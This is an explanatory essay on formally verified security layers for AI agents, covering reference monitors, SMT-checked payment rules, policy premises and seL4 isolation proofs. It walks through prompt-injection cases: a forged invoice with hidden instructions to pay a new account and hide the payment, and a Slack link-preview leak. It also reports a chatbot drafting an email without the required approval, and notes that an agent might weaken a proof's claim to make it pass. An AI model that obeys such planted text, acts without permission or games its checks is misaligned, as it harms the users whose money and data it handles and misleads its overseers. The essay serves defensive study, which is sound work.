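# Formally verified security layers for AI agents: what they can guarantee and where the guarantee stops

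## AI agents, security layers and formal proof

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over many steps. The model itself only writes text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests to do something outside the model, such as sending an email, running a command or making a payment. An agent that makes a mistake or is deceived by an attacker can take an action that cannot be undone.

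One proposed safeguard for AI agents is a formally verified security layer, a separate program that checks every tool call against a fixed set of rules before it runs, then allows or blocks it. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the program enforces those rules in every case the proof covers. The rules should therefore hold even if the model is confused, badly trained or under an attacker's influence. Parts of such a layer already exist, including seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Whether the complete layer prevents a given harm depends on six premises, including that every action passes through it and that the rules express what their owner wanted.

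### One invoice, from email to payment

Take an agent in the office of a small company. It reads mail and invoices, sends mail, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) and pays suppliers up to $1,000 per payment. On Friday the manager asks it to pay the invoices that arrived during the week. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes the work that follows as a loop: plan, select a tool, execute it, update the state, and start again until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. For one invoice the loop runs roughly like this:

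1. An ordinary program, often called the harness, assembles one long text from the company's standing instructions, the list of tools and the manager's request, and passes it to the model.
2. The model answers with a tool call that asks for the week's mail. The harness fetches the mail and adds it to the text. One message, from a supplier called Hallam Paper, contains an invoice for $640.
3. The model produces another tool call: `pay(payee="Hallam Paper", account="4471", amount=640.00)`.
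4. The harness reads this line, attaches the company's banking credentials and sends the order to the bank. The bank's confirmation goes back into the text, and the loop continues.

The model itself never moves money. Between steps 3 and 4 the payment is only a line of text, and a component outside the model can inspect the payee, account and amount before they reach the bank. An outside component can also filter the mail or record its origin when it enters the model's text. It can also restrict where shell commands run, so that no command can reach the bank or the payroll files, whatever it contains. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls the whole arrangement a "security box" in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* and says every interaction between the agent and the outside world should pass through it.

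### Prompt injection

Suppose the message from Hallam Paper is a forgery. Below the invoice, the attacker has added an instruction in white letters on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and telling the reader to pay $980 to a new account and leave this payment out of the summary. If the model makes the tool call for that payment, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. The term covers any text in a document, web page or message that the model treats as an instruction although no authorised person gave it.

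*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Databases suffered from a similar attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model can't enforce that separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's request and the CV. Training the model to give priority to the recruiter's request helps, as does marking the CV as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever fully stop the attack. He advises designers to limit what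 the system can do with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable at least some of the time, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, repeated it through August 2026 with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Agents that can run shell commands freely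 can be much more vulnerable. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in files, archives and terminal output and recorded success rates between 3.2% and 41.9% across 19 models, several of them small or old.

The newest models resist prompt injection better. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). For agents that work in a browser, Anthropic reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That may be enough for many uses. But if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%. An attacker can also send many invoices. If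 each of 200 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one got through would be 63%.

### The reference monitor

Programs that have legitimate access but may be working for an enemy are an old problem. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel how to protect the secret files from a user who had a valid account and could run any program. The office agent is in much the same position after it has read the forged invoice, because it is using genuine credentials to follow a stranger's orders.

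*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, proposed a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user behind it has that particular right, and refuses if not. Anderson set three requirements for any such mechanism, and each has a plain counterpart in the office.

- It must always be invoked. If the agent can send an order to the bank from the shell, without the `pay` tool, then a perfect check on `pay` protects nothing.
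- It must be tamper-proof. If a shell command can edit the file that holds the $1,000 limit, the attacker edits the file first and pays afterwards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether the other two requirements hold in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own region of memory. But most of the operating system, which acted on users' behalf, ran in a mode that suspended this check, so the check did not always take place. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged far too many to analyse. The three requirements still appear, almost in Anderson's words, in the security catalogue of the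 US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, though the control that contains them is in none of the catalogue's standard baselines.

### Testing and proof

The Air Force had also tested whether systems were secure by paying "tiger teams" to break into them. The teams had always succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a failure would have taught the Air Force little, since the system could still have holes that the team had missed.

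In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) illustrated the limits of testing with a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that one has to argue from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

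The same thing happens with a payment limit. Say that each invoice states a net amount *n* and a tax *t*, both in cents, and that the layer must refuse any total above $1,000. A programmer writes the obvious rule:

> allow the payment if n + t ≤ 100,000

She runs it on 1,000 past invoices and gets the right answer every time. But suppose that her program stores whole numbers in 32 bits. The largest number it can hold is then 2,147,483,647, and on typical machines a larger sum wraps round and becomes negative. An invoice with *n* = 2,147,483,647 and *t* = 1, about $21.5 million, gives a total of −2,147,483,648. That is less than 100,000, so the layer allows it. No honest supplier sends such an invoice, which is why no sample of past invoices would reveal the fault, but an attacker can write any number he likes. Testing every pair of non-negative amounts means 2^62 tests, or about 146 years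 at a billion per second. (With fewer possible inputs the difficulty disappears. If a programmer can test all of them, the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes, the test is itself a proof.)

Formal verification begins with a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. Here the specification could be that, for all *n* and *t* between 0 and 2,147,483,647, if the layer allows the payment, then the true sum of *n* and *t* is at most 100,000. Verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of the system meets this specification in every case the model covers.

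An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, can do the job here without help. It is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula, and produces them if they exist. The programmer asks it for the thing she hopes not to find: two amounts that the layer allows and whose true sum is over the limit. For the rule above, the solver returns a pair like the $21.5 million invoice. She rewrites the rule:

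> allow the payment if n ≤ 100,000 and t ≤ 100,000 − n

Now the subtraction cannot wrap round, because *n* lies between 0 and 100,000. Adding *n* to both sides of the second condition therefore gives *n* + *t* ≤ 100,000. The solver reports that no offending pair exists among all 2^62.

Proving larger claims, for instance about a whole operating-system kernel, usually requires a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle. A person or another program supplies the argument, and the proof assistant checks each step with a small trusted core. This method can prove much more than a solver alone, but it takes a great deal of labour.

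Even this toy proof has limits. If the programmer had modelled *n* and *t* as ordinary mathematical integers, which have no largest value, the solver would have approved her first rule, and the deployed program would still have paid out $21.5 million. The specification also covers only amounts, so the forged Hallam Paper payment of $980 satisfies it. To stop that payment, the company has to add a rule to its policy (the set of rules by which the monitor allows or denies actions), such as one that allows payments only to accounts the bookkeeper has approved. A theorem about enforcement cannot supply this rule. Irvine states explicitly in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* that the concept leaves open whether a policy is appropriate.

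### Model, judge and layer

People who propose making agents safe by verification, or by an outside check, may mean quite different things. One is to verify the neural network itself, which means proving that it never produces a payment an attacker asked for, whatever text it receives. Nobody knows how to write that specification, since the same sentence about a change of bank may be honest in one email and fraudulent in another. The network also lacks the kind of structure that Dijkstra wanted to argue from. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, has about eight billion numerical parameters, set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers have proved narrow properties of much smaller networks, but those proofs fall far short of a proof about fraud.

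Another approach is to have a second model judge the incoming mail or the proposed payment and raise an alarm. This judge can catch attacks that no rule anticipated, but it is also a neural network and may read the attacker's text, so it again offers only a success rate. On a difficult subset of their tests, where 58.2% of attacks succeeded without any defence, Nguyen and colleagues found that existing guard models still let about 44% through. Those guards were built for chat, and better ones will probably come. Giving the agent itself stricter instructions reduced the figure further, to 14.3%, with uneven losses in useful work. AWS offers such classifiers as a complement to its deterministic controls, and expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of those controls. The security layer would then lose the part of its proof that covered the replaced controls.

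Here, verification applies to the layer around a model that is itself unverified. The theorem is that, for any tool call, the layer passes it on only if the policy allows it. In the proof, the model is just a source of arbitrary requests, so its size, training and susceptibility to forged invoices don't matter. The layer can be verified because it is small and its developers can state exactly what it should do, neither of which is true of the model. The repaired payment rule, for example, is one line long, and its specification is one sentence.

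The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. For the office agent, it includes the payment check and its policy, the code that hands approved orders to the bank, the store of banking credentials, the operating system and hardware underneath, and the tools that checked the proof and compiled the program. Dehghantanha also includes the model's weights and standing instructions, which is right for an agent whose safety depends on the model behaving well. A verified layer is meant to remove those two from the list, but somebody still has to prove or trust each of the other items. Anderson already assumed that the system identified its users correctly, guards and locks protected the machine, the communication lines were secure, and the hardware worked.

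## The case for building agents on a verified layer

Since 2024, several researchers and companies have proposed a verified layer for agents. They promise only that certain actions will not happen, not that the agent will do its job well. Guaranteed Safe AI, a far more ambitious research programme, aims to prove limits on physical and social harm.

### From checked actions to checked plans

Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues presented *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The paper describes a security analyser that sits between an agent and its tools. The analyser receives a trace, a list of all messages, tool calls and tool outputs so far. Each of its rules describes a forbidden pattern using variables and conditions on them. Before a tool call runs, the analyser tries every way of matching a rule's variables to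 items in the trace, and it blocks the call if any match satisfies all the rule's conditions.

For the office agent, a rule might have two variables, *a* and *b*:

> block if *a* reads mail, *b* runs a shell command, and *a* comes before *b*

Once the agent has opened the forged invoice, it can't run any shell command, whatever instructions are written in the white text. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the forgery. The rule also blocks legitimate commands after legitimate emails, so a company that needs its agent to run commands after reading email has to write a more specific rule. Balunović and colleagues contrast this with a prompt-injection detector. When they tried the detector on five lines of customer feedback, it flagged a harmless line and missed the only attack.

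Their guarantee also has limits. A rule's condition can be any Python function, including a classifier that guesses whether a text contains personal data, and such a rule is no more reliable than the classifier. They also prove nothing about the analyser's own code. Snyk, a security company, later bought Invariant Labs, the firm behind the analyser, and advertises strong guarantees alongside prompt injection detection in one product.

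Erik Meijer, a programming-language researcher formerly at Microsoft and Meta, argues in *Guardians of the Agents* (ACM Queue, 2025) that an agent's plan should be checked before it runs. He objects that a monitor that stops an agent halfway has already let the first half happen. In his design, the agent writes its whole plan before it reads any email. The plan is a short program that refers to data only by named placeholders, such as `emails_fetched`. A verifier checks the program against the policy before it runs. An instruction hidden in an email therefore arrives too late to add a step to the plan.

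Meijer also wants the agent to supply a proof that its plan is safe. Nobody then needs to trust the agent, because a false proof fails the check. He compares this to Java and .NET, which check compiled code before they run it. In a more recent talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer argues for treating agents as "guilty until proven innocent" and uses an SMT solver to check their plans against business rules.

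An agent that plans first writes its plan before reading Friday's invoices, so no verifier can prove at that point that each amount is at most $1,000. The plan has to contain the test itself (pay only if the amount is at most $1,000), and the verifier can then prove that no payment in the plan skips it. Meijer accepts that some checks must wait until the plan runs. He expects planning first to make agents more reliable, but concedes that nobody has formally measured its effect on their usefulness.

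By July 2026, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society had ranked formal verification ninth among the field's ten most important areas of work, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Gekker and colleagues want proofs that an agent "can only operate within approved systems", or that it cannot upload more than a set amount of data to outside networks. They expect agents to become too numerous and too fast for people to watch. They also worry that a model with bad goals or poisoned training data could attack the machines it runs on. A proof would rule out a whole class of such attacks, though they say it can't remove every risk.

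The authors do not include formal verification among their ten most cost-effective priorities. One author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that develops oversight tools for agents, and the authors disclose that this recommendation could expand the company's market. RAND, the research institute that employs several of them, had independent reviewers check whether this interest had influenced the work.

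### A small error rate over a thousand steps

Companies have a more immediate motive. At AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that even a tiny error rate ruins a long task. With errors in 0.1% of steps, he put the success rate over 1,000 steps at about 35%, as ITWeb reports. The calculation multiplies the chance of one correct step by itself 1,000 times:

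> 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368

That is about 37%. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one error per 100,000 steps. Garman used his figure to introduce AWS Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's actions against formal rules.

The arithmetic assumes that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at the next. Real errors probably cluster, since an agent that has misread a contract may act on the misreading many times. If errors came in bursts of ten, about 90% of the 1,000-step runs would be faultless at the same average error rate. But an attacker chooses the moment and the wording, so an error rate measured in ordinary work is weak evidence of how often an agent will err under attack.

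Independence matters just as much for the obvious remedy of having a second model review every step. If each model independently erred in 0.1% of steps, both would err together once in a million steps, and 99.9% of the runs would go well. Gekker and colleagues warn against relying on such independence, because models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and be misled by the same inputs. They expect human review, limits built into hardware and formal verification to fail more independently.

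Garman's figure also assumes that every error is fatal. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* (2026) states explicitly that one false step is enough to send the wrong transfer or delete data. That is often true for payments, but an agent that misspells a file name usually gets an error message and tries again. If only one error in twenty did lasting damage, about 95% of the runs would avoid such damage.

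A verified layer affects this last assumption. The model errs as often as before, but the layer turns some of its errors into refusals. A refused payment may still leave an invoice unpaid, so unless the agent recovers from the refusal, the share of successful runs stays at 37%. The layer limits the damage in the other 63%, but only for the kinds of error its policy covers.

### Six premises

Suppose the harm is a large loss of money through the office agent's payments. The company chooses a security property that should prevent it: the agent pays out at most $5,000 a week, and only to accounts the bookkeeper has approved. A verified layer prevents the harm if six premises hold.

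1. Mediation: every effect that the agent has on the outside world passes through the layer.
2. Correctness: the layer meets its specification, so it passes an action on only if the policy allows it.
3. Policy: no sequence of actions that the policy allows can break the security property.
4. Action model: the action that the layer checks is the action that then happens.
5. Adequacy: the security property covers the harm that people fear.
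6. Assumptions: the hardware, the configuration and the people behave as the proofs assume.

These premises are enough to rule out a large loss, as long as the machine and the people behave as assumed. Suppose the company did lose a large sum. The agent's real payments must then have broken the security property (adequacy). All of them went through the layer (mediation), which checked the same payments that the bank carried out (the action model) and passed on only those the policy allows (correctness). But payments the policy allows can't break the property (the policy premise), so the loss can't have happened.

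The argument fails if any of its six premises is false. Mediation, which Anderson also required, fails if a shell command can pay through the bank's website in a browser that the bookkeeper has left open. Correctness fails in the first version of the payment rule, because its 32-bit sum wrapped around. The policy premise can fail even if all the code is correct. For example, a policy that limits each payment to $1,000 but sets no weekly total allows six payments of $980, a total of $5,880.

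Balunović and colleagues found a real failure of the action model. An agent reads a spreadsheet of customer feedback and sends its owner a summary through Slack, a workplace chat service. In the feedback, an attacker has planted an instruction to include a link to the attacker's server, with the document's contents encoded in the address. The message looks internal, but Slack automatically opens links to show a preview, so the server receives the contents before anyone clicks. The researchers reproduced the leak in two widely used agent systems, whose providers then fixed it. The office agent has a similar problem if the layer checks the payee's name and the bank uses only the account number.

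Adequacy is harder to ensure, because people seldom write down everything they want to avoid. An approved supplier who invoices $900 a week for paper he never delivers takes $46,800 in a year without violating the security property. In Meijer's file management example, a user asks to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires only that these two files no longer exist. A plan that deletes every text file meets this specification, so the verifier is right to accept it. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition requiring all other files to stay as they were, which works only if someone thinks to include it.

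The remaining premise, that the assumptions hold, can fail if a fraudster persuades the bookkeeper by phone to approve his account. It can also fail if an administrator sets the layer to record violations without blocking them during a busy month-end and forgets to change it back.

Only correctness and the policy premise are purely mathematical, once somebody has written the specification and the security property. A proof can also support mediation, for example by showing that a program can reach the network only through one channel, but someone has to know which channels exist. The other premises concern the world and need inspection, testing and judgement. This limits what a proof can add. Someone who is 95% sure of each of the six premises should be at least 70% confident in the conclusion, because the chance that any premise is false is at most six times 5%, or 30%. If a proof removes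 all doubt about correctness, that minimum rises to 75%, though the gain is much larger where the code was the weakest point.

### The cost of proofs

The usual objection to formal verification is that it costs too much. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, calls formal correctness proofs "extremely tedious and expensive to create" and thinks they may be worthwhile where errors have extremely serious consequences, as in aircraft collision avoidance. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026), the complexity of formal methods has long confined them to a small community of specialists.

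Language models can now write proofs, and Gekker and colleagues hope this will make it practical to verify infrastructure that was previously out of reach. Models make mistakes in proofs, but these do little harm because the proof checker rejects them and the model can try again.

Recent evidence comes from Dafny, a programming language in which each program carries a contract stating what must be true of the inputs and what the program then guarantees about the outputs. Dafny translates the program and its contract into formulas for the Z3 solver. The solver usually needs help, because a program with loops requires invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and somebody has to find them. In November 2026, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering reported in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* that they had given this work to two language models, Claude Opus 5 and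 Opus 5.5. They verified 37 algorithms, most of them from graph theory, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and over 2,300 lemmas, or intermediate theorems.

Nineteen of the algorithms took about a day from pseudocode to a complete proof. Seven took more than two months, and the slowest took 123 days, though these figures can include long periods when the work had stalled. The hardest was a test of whether a network stays connected after removing any two nodes. It took 14 days and nearly 10,000 lines, and Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. A related algorithm remains unfinished after 16,658 lines. Checking all 37 proofs takes about 20 minutes in total on a desktop computer.

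People still had to decide what to prove. Claude rewrote each published algorithm as pseudocode, noted ambiguities and drafted the contract, which a person then reviewed. Software then locked the contract and every definition it relied on, because a weaker definition would weaken the contract without changing its text. Other checks stopped Claude from adding unproved assumptions. Without such precautions, an agent told to make a proof succeed could make the claim easier to prove. Wesselink and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer may miss an error in the contract, which may make the whole verification worthless.

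The study is weaker evidence about security layers than its numbers make it seem. The algorithms are well known and were probably in the models' training data. One of them, Edmonds' blossom algorithm, needed very little human help, but Claude could draw on an existing Isabelle proof of it. Wesselink and colleagues made no controlled comparison with human experts, and they excluded memory management and other low-level details that a working payment check has to get right. Most importantly, their contracts rest on standard definitions, such as that of a shortest path, and there is no standard definition of which payments a particular company should accept. AI-written proofs reduce the work of establishing correctness, but most of the work of establishing adequacy remains.

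### Formal rules without verified enforcement

Proofs have become easier to produce, but so far this has had little visible effect on how agents ask for and receive permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems, dating from 2024 to early June 2026, that let each user decide what an agent may do. It excludes CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems whose designers fix the policy for all users. Eleven of the 21 systems give their policies some formal basis, such as temporal logic, security labels or a language with strict types. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, through ordinary code or by asking the user.

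None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. The designers of two, *f*-secure and FORGE, formally analysed the architecture but not the program that implements it. The correctness premise therefore still rests on testing and trust for all 21. Six of the systems had no stated threat model (an account of which attackers they defend against and what they protect), which makes adequacy hard to judge too. Michael and Roesner argue that the enforcement code, a small part of an agent, is worth verifying because it must handle requests that nobody anticipated.

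Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents mostly either asked the user for approval repeatedly, which teaches people to click "allow" without reading, or let a language model decide. The Claude chatbot sometimes let the model decide without telling the user. With a tool set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and its explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the code of any of the five, and such products change quickly. AWS Greenlight, announced half a year later, does use automated reasoning to check actions against rules, but proving that one payment obeys a rule does not prove that the checking program has no bugs.

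## Isolation: what a verified kernel guarantees

The mediation premise depends first on the computer the agent runs on. The kernel has to stop a shell command from bypassing the payment check or overwriting it in memory. It is the part of an operating system that fully controls the hardware and divides memory, processor time and devices among all other programs.

Isolation determines which channels exist between programs. A channel may be a shared region of memory, a connection for messages or a device that both programs can use. Permission determines what may pass through an existing channel. If the agent has no channel to the payroll files, nobody needs to write a rule about payroll. The agent does need a channel to the payment check, and the $1,000 limit on what passes through it is a permission rule. Isolation is easier to prove because the kernel can enforce it without interpreting any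 messages.

Mainstream kernels are far too large to verify. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by one of the system's creators, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code. At one to three bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of faults. seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs, which it keeps apart from one another. A separation kernel divides a computer into parts that behave like separate machines joined only by known wires. seL4 can serve as one if developers configure it that way.

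### Capabilities

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and records what its holder may do with that object. The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in numbered slots, in memory that only the kernel can change. When the agent's program sends a request to the payment check, the following happens:

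1. The program asks the kernel to send a message using the capability in slot 7.
2. The kernel looks in slot 7 of that program's own table.
3. If the slot holds a capability for a channel, with the right to send, the kernel delivers the message. Otherwise it returns an error.

An attacker-controlled program can try any slot number, but the number only selects an entry in the program's own table, so guessing can't give it access to anything new.

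For memory, the kernel relies on the processor to enforce access limits, because it can't step in at each of the billions of reads and writes a program makes every second. The kernel uses the capabilities to fill in tables that specify which memory each program may access. The processor checks these tables on every read or write and blocks any that they don't allow. This is how the kernel meets Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

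At start-up, the kernel gives capabilities for all free memory to one initial program, which creates other programs and passes capabilities on to them. A program that holds a capability can make a weaker copy, such as a read-only one, and revoke it later. When a program has the kernel create something, it must supply the memory from its own share. The kernel never takes memory from a common pool for its own records, so a program can't use up the memory other programs need by making endless requests.

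Heiser also credits capabilities with preventing confused-deputy attacks, in which someone without authority tricks a privileged program into using its authority for them. Under an access-control list, the system checks only whether the privileged program may change a file, not on whose behalf it is acting. A capability system can require the requester to supply the capability for the file. This doesn't help much with the forged invoice, because the attacker supplies no capability and the deceived agent pays using the one it legitimately holds. Capabilities can limit how much authority a deceived agent has, but they don't help it determine whose instructions to follow.

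### From the specification to the machine code

The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what its abstract specification allows. The specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how.

The proof relates the states of the two. Let *a* be a state of the specification, *c* a state of the C program, and R(*a*, *c*) the statement that *c* correctly represents *a*. For every kernel operation, the proof establishes:

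> if R(a, c) holds and the C code can go from c to c′, then the specification can go from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds

If the specification and the C code start in matching states, they still match after any number of operations. So if the specification never allows a bad state, the C code never reaches it. The proof also rules out operations whose result C leaves undefined, which excludes common faults such as buffer overflows.

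The proof about the C code still relies on the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code. The seL4 developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. C is also ambiguous, so a compiler may give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proof. Separate tools therefore prove that the compiled kernel matches the C code as the first proof interprets it. Where this second proof exists, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

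According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly when the first proof was finished in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. Heiser puts the correctness proof alone at 11 person-years, excluding the reusable frameworks, and says the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

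Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Dividing a system with a specification of size *n* into *k* equal, independent modules would reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, so ten modules would take a tenth of the work. seL4 gains little from this because its functions depend heavily on one another. A security layer for agents might gain more, since components such as a payment check and a mail filter are largely independent.

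### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could be functionally correct and still be unsafe if its specification were bad, for example if the specification allowed every program to write anywhere in memory. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a formal proof establishes exactly the property stated, which may not be the one intended. The researchers therefore proved further theorems about the specification itself, and these also hold for the C code because the kernel is functionally correct.

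Permissions between programs can be drawn as a diagram in which each program is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may change the second's data. Under the integrity theorem, a program can change only what its arrows allow, whatever code it runs or operations it requests. Programs must also be unable to give one another capabilities that would add forbidden arrows. If there is no arrow from the agent to the payment check, no shell command the agent runs can change the $1,000 limit stored in the check's memory. The theorem formalizes Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

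The confidentiality theorem states that a program can't learn anything from another without authorisation. It is a form of noninterference, the property that changing secret inputs never changes what an unauthorised observer sees. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the theorem holds only between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a timetable. Until recently, developers had to build one timetable into the kernel and keep it for as long as the system ran. Since June 2026, according to Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, a system can load different timetables for different phases, such as one with longer turns while virtual machines start up.

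The original proof of this theorem also required that devices neither access memory directly nor interrupt the processor, according to slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the proof. A network card normally does both, so these conditions matter for any agent that handles mail. The slides also state that the theorem does not cover timing channels (leaks through how long an operation takes).

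### The state of the proofs

Which theorems hold depends on the processor and the kernel's build options. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Proofcraft's later results, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which reports the machine-code proof for RISC-V. A dash means none of the three sources lists the proof as finished.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code | Can host virtual machines |
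|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | yes | – | – | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since August 2026 | – | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | – | – | no |

The last column matters for agents because an office agent needs a shell and a lot of ordinary software. The practical way to run these on seL4 is in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. Only the 64-bit Arm version in the table has both virtual machines and the security theorems, and only since August 2026. seL4 can also host virtual machines on x86 processors, which most office computers use, but no proof covers that version. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical flaw in that version. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine run its own code inside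 the kernel if the program supervising it cooperated.

All the proofs are for a single processor core. Verification of a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core is due to finish in the third quarter of 2028, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*. Another extension gives each program a strict time budget, for example 2 microseconds in every 10, so that a runaway agent can't keep the processor from the payment check. In March 2026, Heiser expected the extension's verification to be complete in 2027. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in June 2026 and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

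A company can therefore run seL4 without having a verified kernel, as Andronick, who heads Proofcraft, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* Andronick also points out that even with a verified kernel, whether the rest of the system is isolated depends on how developers design it and set it up at the start. A developer who gives the agent a capability for the payment check's memory has broken the isolation without any fault in the kernel. For some configurations, developers can describe in a formal language which components should hold which capabilities, and a verified program then sets up the system to match.

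### What the proofs assume

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions. In the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* they are:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the cache of address translations.
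- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and leaves it in a consistent initial state.
- The researchers identified every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe. The proof assistant doesn't check that their list is complete.
- Devices that can access memory directly are absent or behave properly. A faulty driver for such a device could let it overwrite the kernel.
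- For confidentiality only, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. The Foundation knows this to be false, and timing channels are the main exception.

The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the Isabelle proof assistant checked them correctly. The Foundation thinks the items in the list are much more likely to cause trouble, and experience supports this. The Foundation reports that no functional correctness defects have been found in verified code since 2009, while small defects have been found in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations.

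The 16.0.0 release in July 2026 fixed a cache-handling fault that let a program with certain capabilities crash the whole system. The Foundation rated it critical. It was present in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm without virtual machines, including the verified configurations. The proofs had not ruled it out because they assumed correct cache handling. A second fault, rated medium, could let one virtual machine alter a value in a processor register that belonged to another. It also affected verified versions for Arm, including the 64-bit version an agent would need. Neither fault contradicts a theorem, but a system crash would still stop a company's payment check.

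While working on new proofs, developers found some of the other problems fixed in that release. For the next release, 17.0.0, they audited the code that the proofs leave out, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues. With an explicit list of assumptions, auditors know where to look. In seL4 they have to search some hundreds of lines of assembly, the boot code and the interfaces to the hardware, rather than millions of lines of code.

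### Attacks on a helicopter and a quadcopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The test aircraft included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers, who could take over the original systems without much difficulty.

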